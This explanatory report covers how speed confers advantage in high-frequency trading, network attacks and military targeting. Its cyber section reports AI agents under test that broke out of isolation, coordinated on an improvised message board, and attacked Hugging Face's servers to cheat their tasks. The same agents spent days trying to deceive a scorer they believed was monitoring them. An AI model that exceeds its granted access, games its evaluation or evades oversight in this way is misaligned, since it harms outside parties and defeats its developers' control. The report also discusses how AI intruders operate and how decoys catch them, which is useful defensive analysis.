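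## Arriving first: markets in which the fastest takes the prize

When several traders on a stock exchange want the same shares at the same price, the one whose order arrives first can buy them all and leave nothing for the others. In chess, by contrast, even a slow player always gets a turn, because the opponent has to wait.

### A race, step by step

An exchange keeps the offers that nobody has yet accepted in an *order book*. It ranks them by price, with the cheapest offer to sell at the front, and ranks offers at the same price by time of arrival. Suppose the book for one company's shares looks like this:

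| Seller | Shares offered | Price | Time of arrival | Place in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private investor | 200 | £10.00 | 9:31 | 1 |
| Market maker | 1,000 | £10.00 | 9:32 | 2 |
| Pension fund | 800 | £10.03 | 9:30 | 3 |

The pension fund's offer arrived first but is last in the queue because its price is higher. Someone now buys 200 shares, which come from the private investor, and the market maker moves to the front. A market maker is a firm that offers to buy and sell at the same time and makes its money from the difference between its two prices, called the spread.

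Then the price of the same share jumps on another exchange, and the share is now worth £10.02. Until the market maker withdraws its offer, anyone can buy 1,000 shares for £20 less than they are worth. The market maker and two rival firms see the jump at the same instant and respond within microseconds (millionths of a second).

| Time after the jump | Message to the exchange | Result |
|---|---|---|
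| 130 microseconds | Firm A: buy 1,000 shares at £10.00 | Firm A gains £20 |
| 137 microseconds | Market maker: cancel the offer | Too late |
| 142 microseconds | Firm B: buy 1,000 shares at £10.00 | Nothing left to buy |

Firm A's profit is an example of *latency arbitrage*, trading on a price that others have not yet had time to update. All three firms had the same information, but Firm A earned £20 because it was 7 microseconds ahead. It would have earned no more with a lead of a full second, and nothing if its order had arrived 8 microseconds later.

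The market maker is in a weak position even if it is as fast as everyone else, because it has to beat every rival, while only one rival has to beat it. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, give the odds. If *N* equally fast firms react to the same news and one of them has an outdated offer in the book, then

chance that a rival takes the offer = (*N* − 1) ÷ *N*

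With six firms, that is 83%. Market makers cover such losses by widening their spreads, so other investors end up paying for the races.

### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Public trading records leave out failed attempts to buy, so for years nobody could count the races. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, obtained the messages recording those attempts through Britain's financial regulator. Their data contained about 2.2 billion messages, covering the shares of the 350 largest companies on the London exchange over 43 trading days in 2015.

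An episode counted as a race when at least two participants tried to accept or cancel the same offer, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that nobody could have been reacting to the first one. The exchange typically took 150 microseconds to process a message, and the fastest firms needed another 29 microseconds to respond to the result. A second message that arrived sooner than that had to be a response to the same outside event.

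| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per day in an average FTSE 100 share | 537, or about one a minute |
| Most common winning margin | 5 to 10 microseconds |
| Median winning margin | 46 microseconds |
| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume | 22% |
| Average prize | About £2 |
| Races won by the top three firms | 55% |
| Races won by the top six firms | 82% |

In an average FTSE 100 share, the races together lasted 0.043 seconds a day, yet more than a fifth of the day's trading took place in them. In about 4% of races, the messages arrived so close together that small random delays inside the exchange let the second one win.

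The top six firms also accounted for 87% of the losses, since they took part in nearly every race. Their gains came largely from other firms, which made 58% of the offers accepted in races, by value, but accepted only 20%. Cancelling an offer was the winning move in only about one race in ten.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate the total prize at about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. They extrapolated the worldwide figure from nine weeks in one country, and give a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The results also depend on how close together messages must be to count as a race. With a limit of 3 milliseconds, races made up 44% of FTSE 100 volume. For investors, the baseline estimate comes to about £4.20 per £100,000 traded.

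Similar races probably occur in other markets. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) finds trades microseconds apart on CME, the Chicago futures exchange, and treats races as the leading explanation. CME's public data leave out failed attempts, so they cannot confirm this explanation.

### Being fast and being faster

In video games and table tennis, a player who responds a little sooner has a little more time to make a good move, but a race for a single prize rewards finishing ahead of the others. In *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017) tested whether trading profits also depend on being faster than rivals. They studied 16 high-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, in 25 large Swedish shares from 2010 to 2014. They measured latency by how soon a firm placed an order of its own after someone accepted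 one of its waiting offers.

Faster firms earned more. But once Baron and colleagues took account of a firm's rank, its latency in microseconds no longer clearly predicted its revenue. Their estimates for an otherwise average firm were:

| Speed rank | Revenue per day (Swedish kronor) |
|---|---|
| Sixth or lower | 10,900 |
| Second to fifth | 26,300 |
| First | 51,000 |

The fastest firms made more trades but did not earn clearly more per krona traded, which suggests that they were no better than slower firms at judging what a share was worth.

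Whatever makes a firm fast, such as better engineers, might also make it trade better. Baron and colleagues therefore looked at two occasions when the Stockholm exchange sold faster connections and some firms overtook others. The firms that moved up in rank increased their revenue by more than those that moved down. There were only seven such cases, which is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the main result.

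A firm stays fastest only until a rival buys better equipment. Suppose six equally fast firms share Britain's £60 million, and each receives £10 million a year. One of them spends £5 million on a quicker link, wins every race and takes the whole £60 million. The others have to buy the same link or earn nothing. Once all six have it, they are equally fast again and each receives £10 million, but each now spends £5 million of that on the link, or £30 million in total.

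In the Swedish data, the fastest firm's latency fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014, and the rest of the top five, which had started far behind, nearly caught up. Revenue did not become less concentrated in a few firms.

But firms that compete on speed can still keep some of the gains. Baron and colleagues examined the accounts of five trading firms and found profit margins of 27% to 65% of trading revenue. In 2014, the fixed costs of three of them, including technology, were 18% to 27% of revenue. New firms tended to be slower and were more likely to leave the market, which may explain how the leaders kept their profits.

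### What happened to human traders

In the 1990s and early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most financial trades. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reports that high-frequency firms had taken over market making on most exchanges by the late 2000s. The fastest trader often wins by 10 microseconds. A person who reacts in a quarter of a second takes 25,000 times that long, so any price a human market maker posted would be out of date long before they could change it.

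Speed was probably only one of the reasons people lost this work. A computer can also keep thousands of prices up to date at once, at little cost. Trading became cheaper for investors during the changeover, so exchanges and their customers had reasons to prefer machines even where nobody was competing to be first.

Most of today's evidence concerns machines competing with other machines, because people left these contests. In these races, a lead of 10 microseconds can win the whole prize. A machine's lead over a person is vastly larger but would win no more. People who still trade mostly do so in ways that don't depend on arriving first. For example, someone who buys a share to keep for ten years loses very little by buying it a second late.

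Language models are also too slow for these races. In the simulated market of Kang and colleagues, the best trading model took 713 milliseconds to respond. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) lists latency among the main obstacles for trading systems built on language models.

### The flash crash and Knight Capital

Fast trading can also do damage before anyone has time to stop it. At 2:32 p.m. in New York on 6 May 2010, an investment company started a program to sell about $4.1 billion worth of futures on the S&P 500 share index, a total of 75,000 contracts. The program sold in proportion to recent trading volume and ignored the price. High-frequency firms bought many of the contracts, then quickly sold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

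In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, because they were passing the contracts around without absorbing the sales. The fall spread to ordinary shares, and the Dow Jones index was soon almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close. Some shares sold for a cent. Prices recovered most of their losses within about 20 minutes, and the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. According to research that Aldridge cites, high-frequency firms did not start the crash but made it worse.

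A software error at Knight Capital, one of the largest American trading firms, hurt mainly the firm itself. Before the market opened on 1 August 2012, a technician had installed new software for a certain kind of order on seven of the firm's eight servers. The eighth still had old code, which the new orders accidentally activated. That code kept sending orders to the market without recording that earlier ones had been filled.

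While trying to carry out 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second. Its staff could not find the fault at first, and made it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that had been working properly. The firm lost about $460 million, roughly five times the yearly prize in all of Britain's trading races. It survived only with emergency money from investors, and merged with a rival the next year.

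Knight had automated the actions in its decision cycle but not the observation of their results. Its machines placed orders in microseconds, but people needed most of an hour to notice and correct the error, so Knight lost more than it would have with a slower system that had the same fault.

### Rules that take the advantage away

An exchange decides what counts as arriving first, so it can change how much speed is worth.

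The bluntest method is to pause trading. At 2:45:28 on the day of the flash crash, the Chicago exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the S&P contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise. Five seconds is barely enough for a person to read a screen, but it is 500,000 times as long as a 10-microsecond lead, and it gave other buyers time to enter the market. American regulators later introduced pauses for individual shares. In March 2020, American exchanges halted all share trading for 15 minutes on each of four days.

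A halt also stops people who have good reasons to trade. Taiwan's exchange shortened its pauses after investors complained that they could not adjust their holdings during a sell-off, according to TaiwanPlus' *Taiwan Stock Exchange Eases Trading Rules To Boost Liquidity*. Analysts warned that shorter pauses could mean larger price swings.

A *speed bump* delays messages by a fixed or random time. Its effect depends on whose messages it delays. If the exchange in the example held back every message for a millisecond, Firm A would still arrive 7 microseconds before the market maker. If it delayed only orders to buy, the market maker could cancel in time. In *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*, Khapko and Zoican tested both versions in a laboratory market where participants could pay for faster technology. Delaying everyone equally did not change how much participants invested in speed,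 but delaying only some messages reduced that investment by 20%.

Real speed bumps have had similarly modest effects. *Securing Passive Liquidity* (Le Moign, 2024) found that a one-sided delay on the derivatives exchange Eurex made trading there easier and protected market makers. Zhu (2022) found that the 350-microsecond delay on the American exchange IEX improved the market as a whole, while a speed bump on NYSE American made little difference. *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?* (Aramian and Comerton-Forde, 2023) concludes from the research that a speed bump helps the exchange that uses it, but that its effect on the wider market is still unclear. The exchanges in these studies were often small, and some changed their fees at the same time.

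*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposed a more thorough change, the *frequent batch auction*. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, then carry out all possible trades at a single price. In the example, all three messages would almost certainly fall into the same batch. The market maker's cancellation would count, although it came after Firm A's order. If the market maker had not cancelled, Firms A and B would have had to outbid each other, pushing the price towards £10.02.

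Speed would help only if a batch happened to close between two messages. For a lead of 10 microseconds, the chance of this is

10 ÷ 100,000 = 0.01%

A tenth of a second is still too short for people to react, so batching orders at that interval ends the speed race among machines without letting human traders compete again.

Taiwan provides the best test, though its exchange moved in the opposite direction, from auctions to continuous trading. Until March 2020, it held an auction about every five seconds, which gave an attentive person time to respond to news. Indriawan and colleagues compared Taiwan's 100 largest shares with shares in South Korea. After the switch, as the theory predicts, market makers lost more to better-timed orders, and trading costs rose. But costs rose mainly in the most heavily traded shares and did not change overall in the least traded ones.

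Others judge Taiwan's switch to continuous trading more favourably. A 2026 study that Aldridge describes found that shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and more accurately priced, although fast traders captured more of the gains and individual investors in smaller companies lost more. Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) compares Taiwan's exchange with Hong Kong's and finds that the switch narrowed spreads and raised volume, but the firm is a large market maker with an interest in continuous trading. The switch also coincided with the start of the pandemic, which disrupted every market used for comparison. Auctions seem to protect slower traders in busy shares, but in quiet ones the disadvantage of waiting for the next auction may outweigh the benefit.

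Exchanges have little reason to adopt the proposal. They earn money by selling fast connections, as *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) notes, and Taiwan's trading volume rose when the auctions ended, which meant more fees.

An exchange can also make money by auctioning first place. Arbitrum, a blockchain network on which people trade cryptocurrencies, auctions a 200-millisecond head start for one minute at a time. Delays on the network are partly random, so traders used to send many copies of an order, hoping one would arrive first. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (Capponi and Zhu, 2025) found that after the auctions began, traders sent fewer duplicates and the platform's revenue rose relative to that of comparable networks. Traders without the head start failed more often.

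### Steady profits, little control

Winning many small races can bring in a very reliable income. Virtu, one of the firms in the Swedish study, told investors that it had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days.

That income gives a firm little say over the economy. A fast trader earns money by accepting other traders' offers, and being faster does not make those offers larger or more frequent. Most high-frequency firms also end the day with few shares, so they have little voting power over what companies build or whom they hire. Central banks set interest rates over weeks and months, and a lead of 10 microseconds does not affect their decisions.

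Aquilina and colleagues point out that the winners have an interest in keeping the rules that make races possible. The winners can spend some of their profits on lobbying, but they have to persuade regulators, who may take years to decide and do not favor whoever files first.

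## Finishing before the defender responds: attacks on computer networks

A fast program attacking a computer network often still faces people, whereas the fastest machines in financial markets now race mainly against one another. An intruder has to find and take what it wants before the network's owners notice, work out what has happened and block its access. Because this can take them hours or days, the program may benefit from its full speed advantage over a person, not just the last few microseconds.

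### Why networks suit a fast attacker

Sony's table tennis robot is limited by the speed of its arm, but an attack on a network happens entirely inside computers. The intruder's program sends a command and usually gets the reply in well under a second. Deciding what to try next takes up most of the cycle, so by Amdahl's law, speeding up that step helps most. A refused command also causes little delay, because the program can send another immediately.

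The security company CrowdStrike estimates that an AI agent can carry out about 1,500 commands an hour, while a person usually manages a few dozen. The estimate appears in *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* ("The speed of automated attacks is growing"), a survey of attack speeds on the Russian site iXBT. CrowdStrike says the agents gain their advantage by running through known methods quickly and linking the steps automatically, and don't necessarily need previously unknown flaws.

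This is an advantage in throughput. If each attempt has a chance *p* of working, then after *n* attempts

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose each attempt to break in has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working. A person who makes 36 attempts in an hour has a 3.5% chance of getting in, and an agent that makes 1,500 has a 78% chance. The person would need almost 42 hours to make as many attempts. This calculation assumes that every attempt could work, which is false if there is no flaw to find. Guessing a well-chosen encryption key would also take too many attempts at any realistic speed.

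Each attempt may also set off an alarm. If an attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and a 0.2% chance of raising the alarm, the alarm comes first about two times in three, however fast the intruder works. Speed matters more once the alarm has sounded. If the defender takes an hour to respond, a human intruder can make 36 more attempts, while the agent can make 1,500.

### How fast intruders move

*Breakout time* is how long an intruder takes to move to another machine after first entering a network. Defenders watch it closely because an intruder on one computer is much easier to remove than an intruder on twenty. CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest case at 27 seconds. According to Business Standard, the average was 118 minutes in 2018, when the company introduced the measure, and 98 minutes in 2021.

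AI cannot account for all of that fall. The average covers criminal intrusions in general, including those that people carried out by hand, and 20 minutes of the drop came before language models could run an attack. Other figures concern AI agents specifically. The next table combines CrowdStrike's numbers with figures from Palo Alto Networks, another security company, and from Amazon, which recorded an attack on a decoy system.

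| Measure | Time or rate | Company | Attackers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average breakout time, 2025 | 29 minutes | CrowdStrike | Criminals in general |
| Fastest breakout, 2025 | 27 seconds | CrowdStrike | Criminals in general |
| First entry to data theft, fastest cases | 72 minutes | Palo Alto Networks | Not limited to AI |
| Commands per hour | About 1,500 | CrowdStrike | AI agents |
| New approach after a failed attempt | 29 seconds | CrowdStrike | One AI agent |
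| Complete attack on a decoy system | 12 minutes 42 seconds | Amazon | One AI agent |

In a campaign against medical organizations in Argentina, the attackers used one agent to choose tasks and another to carry them out. After the defences blocked the first attempt, the attackers' system changed its approach in 29 seconds, and 17 minutes later it had stolen login data. The campaign compromised at least 15 organizations.

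Unit 42, the team at Palo Alto Networks that investigates break-ins, describes an attacker who used AI agents to do weeks of work in less than ten hours. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* reports the company's estimate that the work would have taken several people around two weeks. The comparison is an experienced guess, because nobody carried out the same attack by hand. Unit 42 learned about the attacker's tools partly from the attacker, who described them during negotiations.

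CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against fast attacks, so they have a reason to publicize the fastest ones. Slower results get less attention. Researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere released an agent built on a freely available model into a virtual company network, and the agent took about a week to gain control of nearly 70% of the machines.

### The defender's stages

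A defender has to detect an intrusion, investigate it, decide what to do, contain it by cutting the intruder off, and repair the damage. Many security teams have used the 1-10-60 rule as a target: one minute to detect a threat, ten to investigate it and 60 to remove it. If the steps follow one another, the response takes 71 minutes. That is 47 minutes faster than the average breakout time in 2018, but 42 minutes slower than the average in 2025.

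Real responses can take far longer. On 21 September 2026, an AI agent broke into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), whose mostly volunteer researchers look for software flaws and warn the people affected. The last column of the table shows how many commands an agent could issue during each stage at CrowdStrike's rate of 1,500 an hour. The attacking agent's actual rate is unknown.

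| Stage of DIVD's response | Time taken | Share of the total | Commands possible at 1,500 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the intrusion | 19 minutes | 1% | 475 |
| Preparing a first response | 19 hours | 67% | 28,500 |
| Containing the attack | 9 hours | 32% | 13,500 |

Instant detection would have shortened the response by only 1%. If DIVD had instead prepared its first response in 19 minutes, it would have finished almost three times as fast.

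The agent gained full control of DIVD's helpdesk system within seconds, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026). Even a defender who met the one-minute target would have been too late to prevent that. But the agent did not take over the whole network in the next 28 hours. DIVD had divided its network into separate parts, and its staff stopped the agent from going deeper, though it had already copied some data.

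DIVD called the attack "loud and very very messy". The agent interfered with its own work, and the long explanations it wrote in its code comments made it easier for investigators to reconstruct what it had done.

### From the disclosure of a flaw to its repair

Intruders often enter through a flaw that the software's maker has already disclosed. Disclosure starts a slower race between attackers learning to exploit the flaw and thousands of organizations installing the patch.

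Attackers are getting faster at exploiting disclosed flaws, and defenders are getting slower at repairing them. *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* reports that the average time from disclosure to the first attempt at exploitation fell from 115 days in 2024 to 44 in 2025. Verizon, a telecommunications company that also sells security services, found that the median time to repair a flaw fully, once attackers were using it, rose from 32 days to 43 between 2025 and 2026. Subtracting these figures doesn't show whether defenders finish first, because the 44 days is an average over disclosed flaws and the 43 days is a median for flaws already under attack.

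On 17 August 2026, the software company GitLab released a fix for a critical flaw. Researchers saw attempts to exploit the flaw within two days of its disclosure, according to SANS, a security training organization. If an organization took 43 days to install the fix, the median Verizon reported, it would have been exposed to such attempts for about 41 days.

The security company Qualys examined 52 flaws and found that attackers began exploiting 46 of them before organizations had finished installing the patches. In half of the cases, the attacks started before the flaw was public, so no user could have installed a patch quickly enough to prevent them.

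In June 2026, the American cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies a shorter deadline of three days to deal with the most dangerous flaws, including those that attackers could exploit automatically. SANS reports that on 7 July, CISA gave agencies until 10 July to deal with four flaws. Three days is much better than 43, but meeting that deadline would still have been a day too late for the first attempts against GitLab.

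It is unclear how much of the attackers' gain comes from AI. After serious flaws in the programming language PHP were disclosed on 21 October 2026, the web security firm Cloudflare saw millions of hacking attempts, but nobody has established whether AI was behind them. Older automated tools can also send the same attack to a million addresses.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, although OpenAI had not asked them to. OpenAI had given them ExploitGym, a set of computer security tasks, an estimated 30% to 40% of which are impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some thought data held by Hugging Face would help.

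Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the events for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. Their counts are approximate because the agents sometimes made mistakes.

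OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated. About 1,200 of them found a message board that one agent had improvised. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and roughly 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 23:00 | An agent sets up the message board |
| 9 July, three hours after the first message | 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages |
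| 10 July, 09:40 | An agent finds working Hugging Face login credentials |
| 11 July, 04:40 | The same agent gets data out of a Hugging Face server |
| 11 July, about 12:00 | Hundreds of agents switch to the attack |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | Another agent runs its own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents, including the main coordinators, stop running |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |

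The agents gained administrator control over several groups of Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

Their rate of action was surprisingly modest. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July:

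17,600 actions ÷ 107.8 hours ≈ 163 actions per hour

CrowdStrike's figure for a single agent is nine times as high. At 1,500 commands an hour each, 700 agents could have sent 17,600 commands in about a minute. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because Hugging Face counted only the actions it could recover, and the agents did much of their work elsewhere. Even so, the speed of sending commands clearly did not limit the agents. They spent most of their time finding out what would work, including the 19 hours between finding the credentials and getting the first data.

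Having many agents helped with that search. Each of the main discoveries came from a single agent, but hundreds were looking, and once one posted a result, the others could build on it within hours. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, though they did not test this by running agents in isolation. In some experiments, an agent deliberately gave up its own chance of success, for instance by ending its run so that the others could learn how the scoring worked. A lone agent that did this could not use what it learned, however fast it thought. Wijk and colleagues also found it hard to tell how much of the coordination was useful and how much was a distraction.

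Speed mattered more against the defenders. The agents went from their first data to broad access in about a day. Hugging Face needed two days to end the attack after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. By then most of the agents had stopped, probably because some outside process had ended their runs. Intruders working at a quarter of the pace, however numerous, would probably have lost access before getting nearly as far.

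OpenAI responded even more slowly, despite earlier warnings. Its technical report on the incident describes an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using an improvised message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected server offline the same day. It resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board by the end of 8 July. OpenAI detected further suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had ended the attack. A faster alarm in June would have changed little, because the people who received it decided to continue the test.

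The agents made a worse mistake, which in Boyd's terms was faulty orientation despite a fast loop. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary of the investigation that they had a universal way to cheat within four hours. But they believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they spent the following days looking for a way to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face to get around this check, but OpenAI was not running one, and they could simply have submitted their answers.

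### Decoys and the later stages of an attack

Defenders can plant decoys, which are fake files or login details that no honest user has any reason to touch, so an intruder who uses one raises an alarm. Horizon3, a company that tests clients' defences by attacking them, found that 21 AI models fell for decoys 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers. Some models fell for them more than 90% of the time.

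If these rates applied to each decoy independently, an AI intruder would have a 21.5% chance of getting past one decoy, 4.6% of getting past two and 1% of getting past three. A human hacker's chances would be 63%, 40% and 25%. But an intruder that recognizes one decoy will probably recognize others like it, so extra decoys help less than this.

Horizon3's chief executive, Snehal Antani, says the models fall for decoys because they were trained on public security reports, which describe the kinds of files worth stealing, and have little information about how a particular company arranges its network. He overstates the case when he says that well-placed decoys, combined with a process for reacting to them, can make AI attackers "completely obsolete". He concedes that a capable attacker may see through the deception, and developers could also train models to be more cautious about possible decoys.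 A decoy also speeds up only detection, which took DIVD 19 minutes out of more than 28 hours.

Another security company, Ensign InfoSecurity, tested ten leading models on a complete attack. All ten broke into the test system, which Ensign considered trivial, but at least half struggled to steal login details and move between machines consistently. This fits Antani's explanation, because the first step is much the same everywhere, while later steps depend on the network the intruder has entered. A model that tries the wrong things quickly may also produce more activity for defenders to notice.

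### Automated defence

Defenders can also use AI to detect and investigate attacks faster. At Hugging Face, a language model sorted through security alerts and helped to detect the break-in. AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would usually take days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company lost some time because the commercial models it tried first refused to handle the attack data. Their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own computers.

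DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge measured how quickly programs can repair software without human help. In the final in August 2025, systems from seven teams searched 54 million lines of code in which the organizers had planted flaws. They found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. By DARPA's count, they took 45 minutes on average to submit a repair, and each task cost about $152.

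The challenge's 45 minutes and Verizon's 43 days cover different work. The programs in the challenge wrote repairs, while Verizon measured how long organizations took to finish applying them, and often a repair already exists when that work begins. Automatic repair would help most with flaws for which nobody has written a repair yet. On 1 October 2026, ten days after the attack on DIVD, neither of the two flaws the agent had used had a repair, though users could avoid one by upgrading to a newer version of the software.

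Deciding and containing are harder to automate, because disconnecting the wrong computer also does damage. Suchit Karnik of the technology company RAH Infotech told Business Standard that attackers can experiment without worrying about false alarms, while defenders have to be sure that an automated decision won't disrupt the business. If a program checks a million events a day, wrongly flags one in 10,000 and disconnects a machine each time, it will make 100 mistaken disconnections a day. With one real intrusion a month, that is about 3,000 mistakes for every correct disconnection.

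Karnik expects most companies to let AI investigate alerts and take routine actions while people make the critical decisions. A program might isolate a single laptop immediately but need a person's approval to shut down a hospital's patient records system. An intruder who has reached those records can keep working until someone approves the shutdown.

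## Planning and striking faster: military command

Software can propose a military target within seconds, but officers have to check the proposal before acting on it because a mistaken strike kills people. This review slows military headquarters just as it slows companies that want a person to approve each shutdown. Aircraft and ammunition also take just as long to arrive when a computer chooses where to send them.

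### The steps of a strike

The US Air Force divides a strike into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess (Arquilla, 2026, *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*). The American military's main software for this work is Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven marks possible targets in satellite and drone images, puts information from many sources on one map, ranks the aircraft and weapons that could strike, and passes on the order. Staff used to move the same information by hand between eight or nine systems.

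| Step | What it involves | What software shortens | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Spotting a possible target | Searching images and messages | Getting a satellite or drone into position |
| Fix | Confirming what and where it is | Comparing sources | Collecting information nobody has yet |
| Track | Following it if it moves | Matching one image to the next | Keeping a sensor over it |
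| Target | Choosing a weapon and approving the strike | Ranking the options, forwarding the request | Legal and political judgment |
| Engage | Delivering the weapon | Sending the order | Loading, fuelling and flying |
| Assess | Checking the damage | Comparing images from before and after | Getting new images, learning who was inside |

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalls that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software gathered the data instantly, they would finish about 33 times sooner (1 ÷ 0.03). Maven has recognized objects quickly, but less accurately than human analysts. Pentagon data from 2024, which Air Force Times cites, put its accuracy at about 60%, compared with 84% for the analysts, and below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved since.

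Faster computing hardly shortens the engage step. A Tomahawk cruise missile flies at about 880 kilometres an hour, so it needs 68 minutes to reach a target 1,000 kilometres away. American air commanders still plan each day's flights over a 72-hour cycle. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks AI could shorten that cycle and speed up ammunition resupply. The main obstacle it found was that units keep the necessary data in slides and in spreadsheets of their own design.

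Approval, by contrast, is slow because it requires legal and policy judgment. Summers (2026) explains in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that in British practice, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. A lawful strike may still divide a coalition or turn a local population against the attacker, and no fixed rule determines how much weight to give those risks.

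Faster targeting helps most when the target moves, because a fixed target such as a bridge will still be there an hour later. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers and then drove off. A launcher could be miles away by the time American radar had located it, according to CNA's *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’*.

### Smaller staffs and quicker plans

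The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reports that about 20 people using the software matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a hundredfold gain in throughput per person. Passing on a target is also faster and now takes the corps under a minute, according to C4ISRNET.

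The comparison is between an exercise and a real war. Probasco also leaves out most details of the system because the military is still using it, so outsiders cannot check what "performance" included.

Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. Arquilla objects that this would leave under four seconds for each. He is right if one person makes all the decisions in turn, but 20 people working at once would have 72 seconds for each decision. Even that is very little time to check whether a building's database entry is still correct.

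The US Air Force tested planning software in a series of experiments in Las Vegas in 2025. In the second, DASH 2, seven teams of developers had two weeks to build programs that match weapons to targets. The experimenters then compared crews with and without the software. The programs made recommendations in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people alone, with about the same accuracy, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). Two of the programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At one minute per solution, an officer would need five hours to review the solutions to a single problem.

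DASH 3 tested whole plans. Seven teams again supplied the software, and American, Canadian and British officers worked with it in a simulated battle. The programs had to allow for risk, fuel, timing, routes and the mix of forces. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives the Air Force's results:

| | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce plans | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute |
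| Share of plans that were usable | 48% | 97% (best system) |

The second row compares the best program with typical human performance. The Air Force has not said how many plans the figures cover or how the judges scored them. The simulation could not fully include weather, so organizers announced closed airfields and delays by hand. One participant called some of the AI plans "80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. Results had been less impressive earlier in the series. A general told Breaking Defense (2025) at the time that people still had to make sure all the plans were viable, and that developers could not build in every check in two weeks.

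Saving 18 minutes shortens a 72-hour planning cycle by 0.4%. The same saving could matter far more when a crew has to replan during a mission, for instance because an enemy radar has just appeared on its route.

### Strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Maven, with Anthropic's Claude as its language model, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS says this was ten times what had been possible before Maven, but does not explain how it measured the earlier limit.

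That pace did not last. The total passed 13,000 targets after a month according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), or within 38 days according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. The average after the first day was therefore between about 320 and 410 targets a day. Commanders had probably chosen many of the first day's targets well in advance, and later strikes depended on aircraft, crews and weapons that could not all be ready every day.

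Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces, said AI had cut work that took hours or days to seconds and let leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". He added that people always made the final decisions. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of the Air Force's special operations command, said threat warnings that used to take 20 or 30 minutes to reach a cockpit now took two or three seconds. An aircraft flying at 600 kilometres an hour covers 200 to 300 kilometres in 20 to 30 minutes, but less than one kilometre in three seconds, so the faster warning could easily determine whether a crew turns away before it comes within range of a missile.

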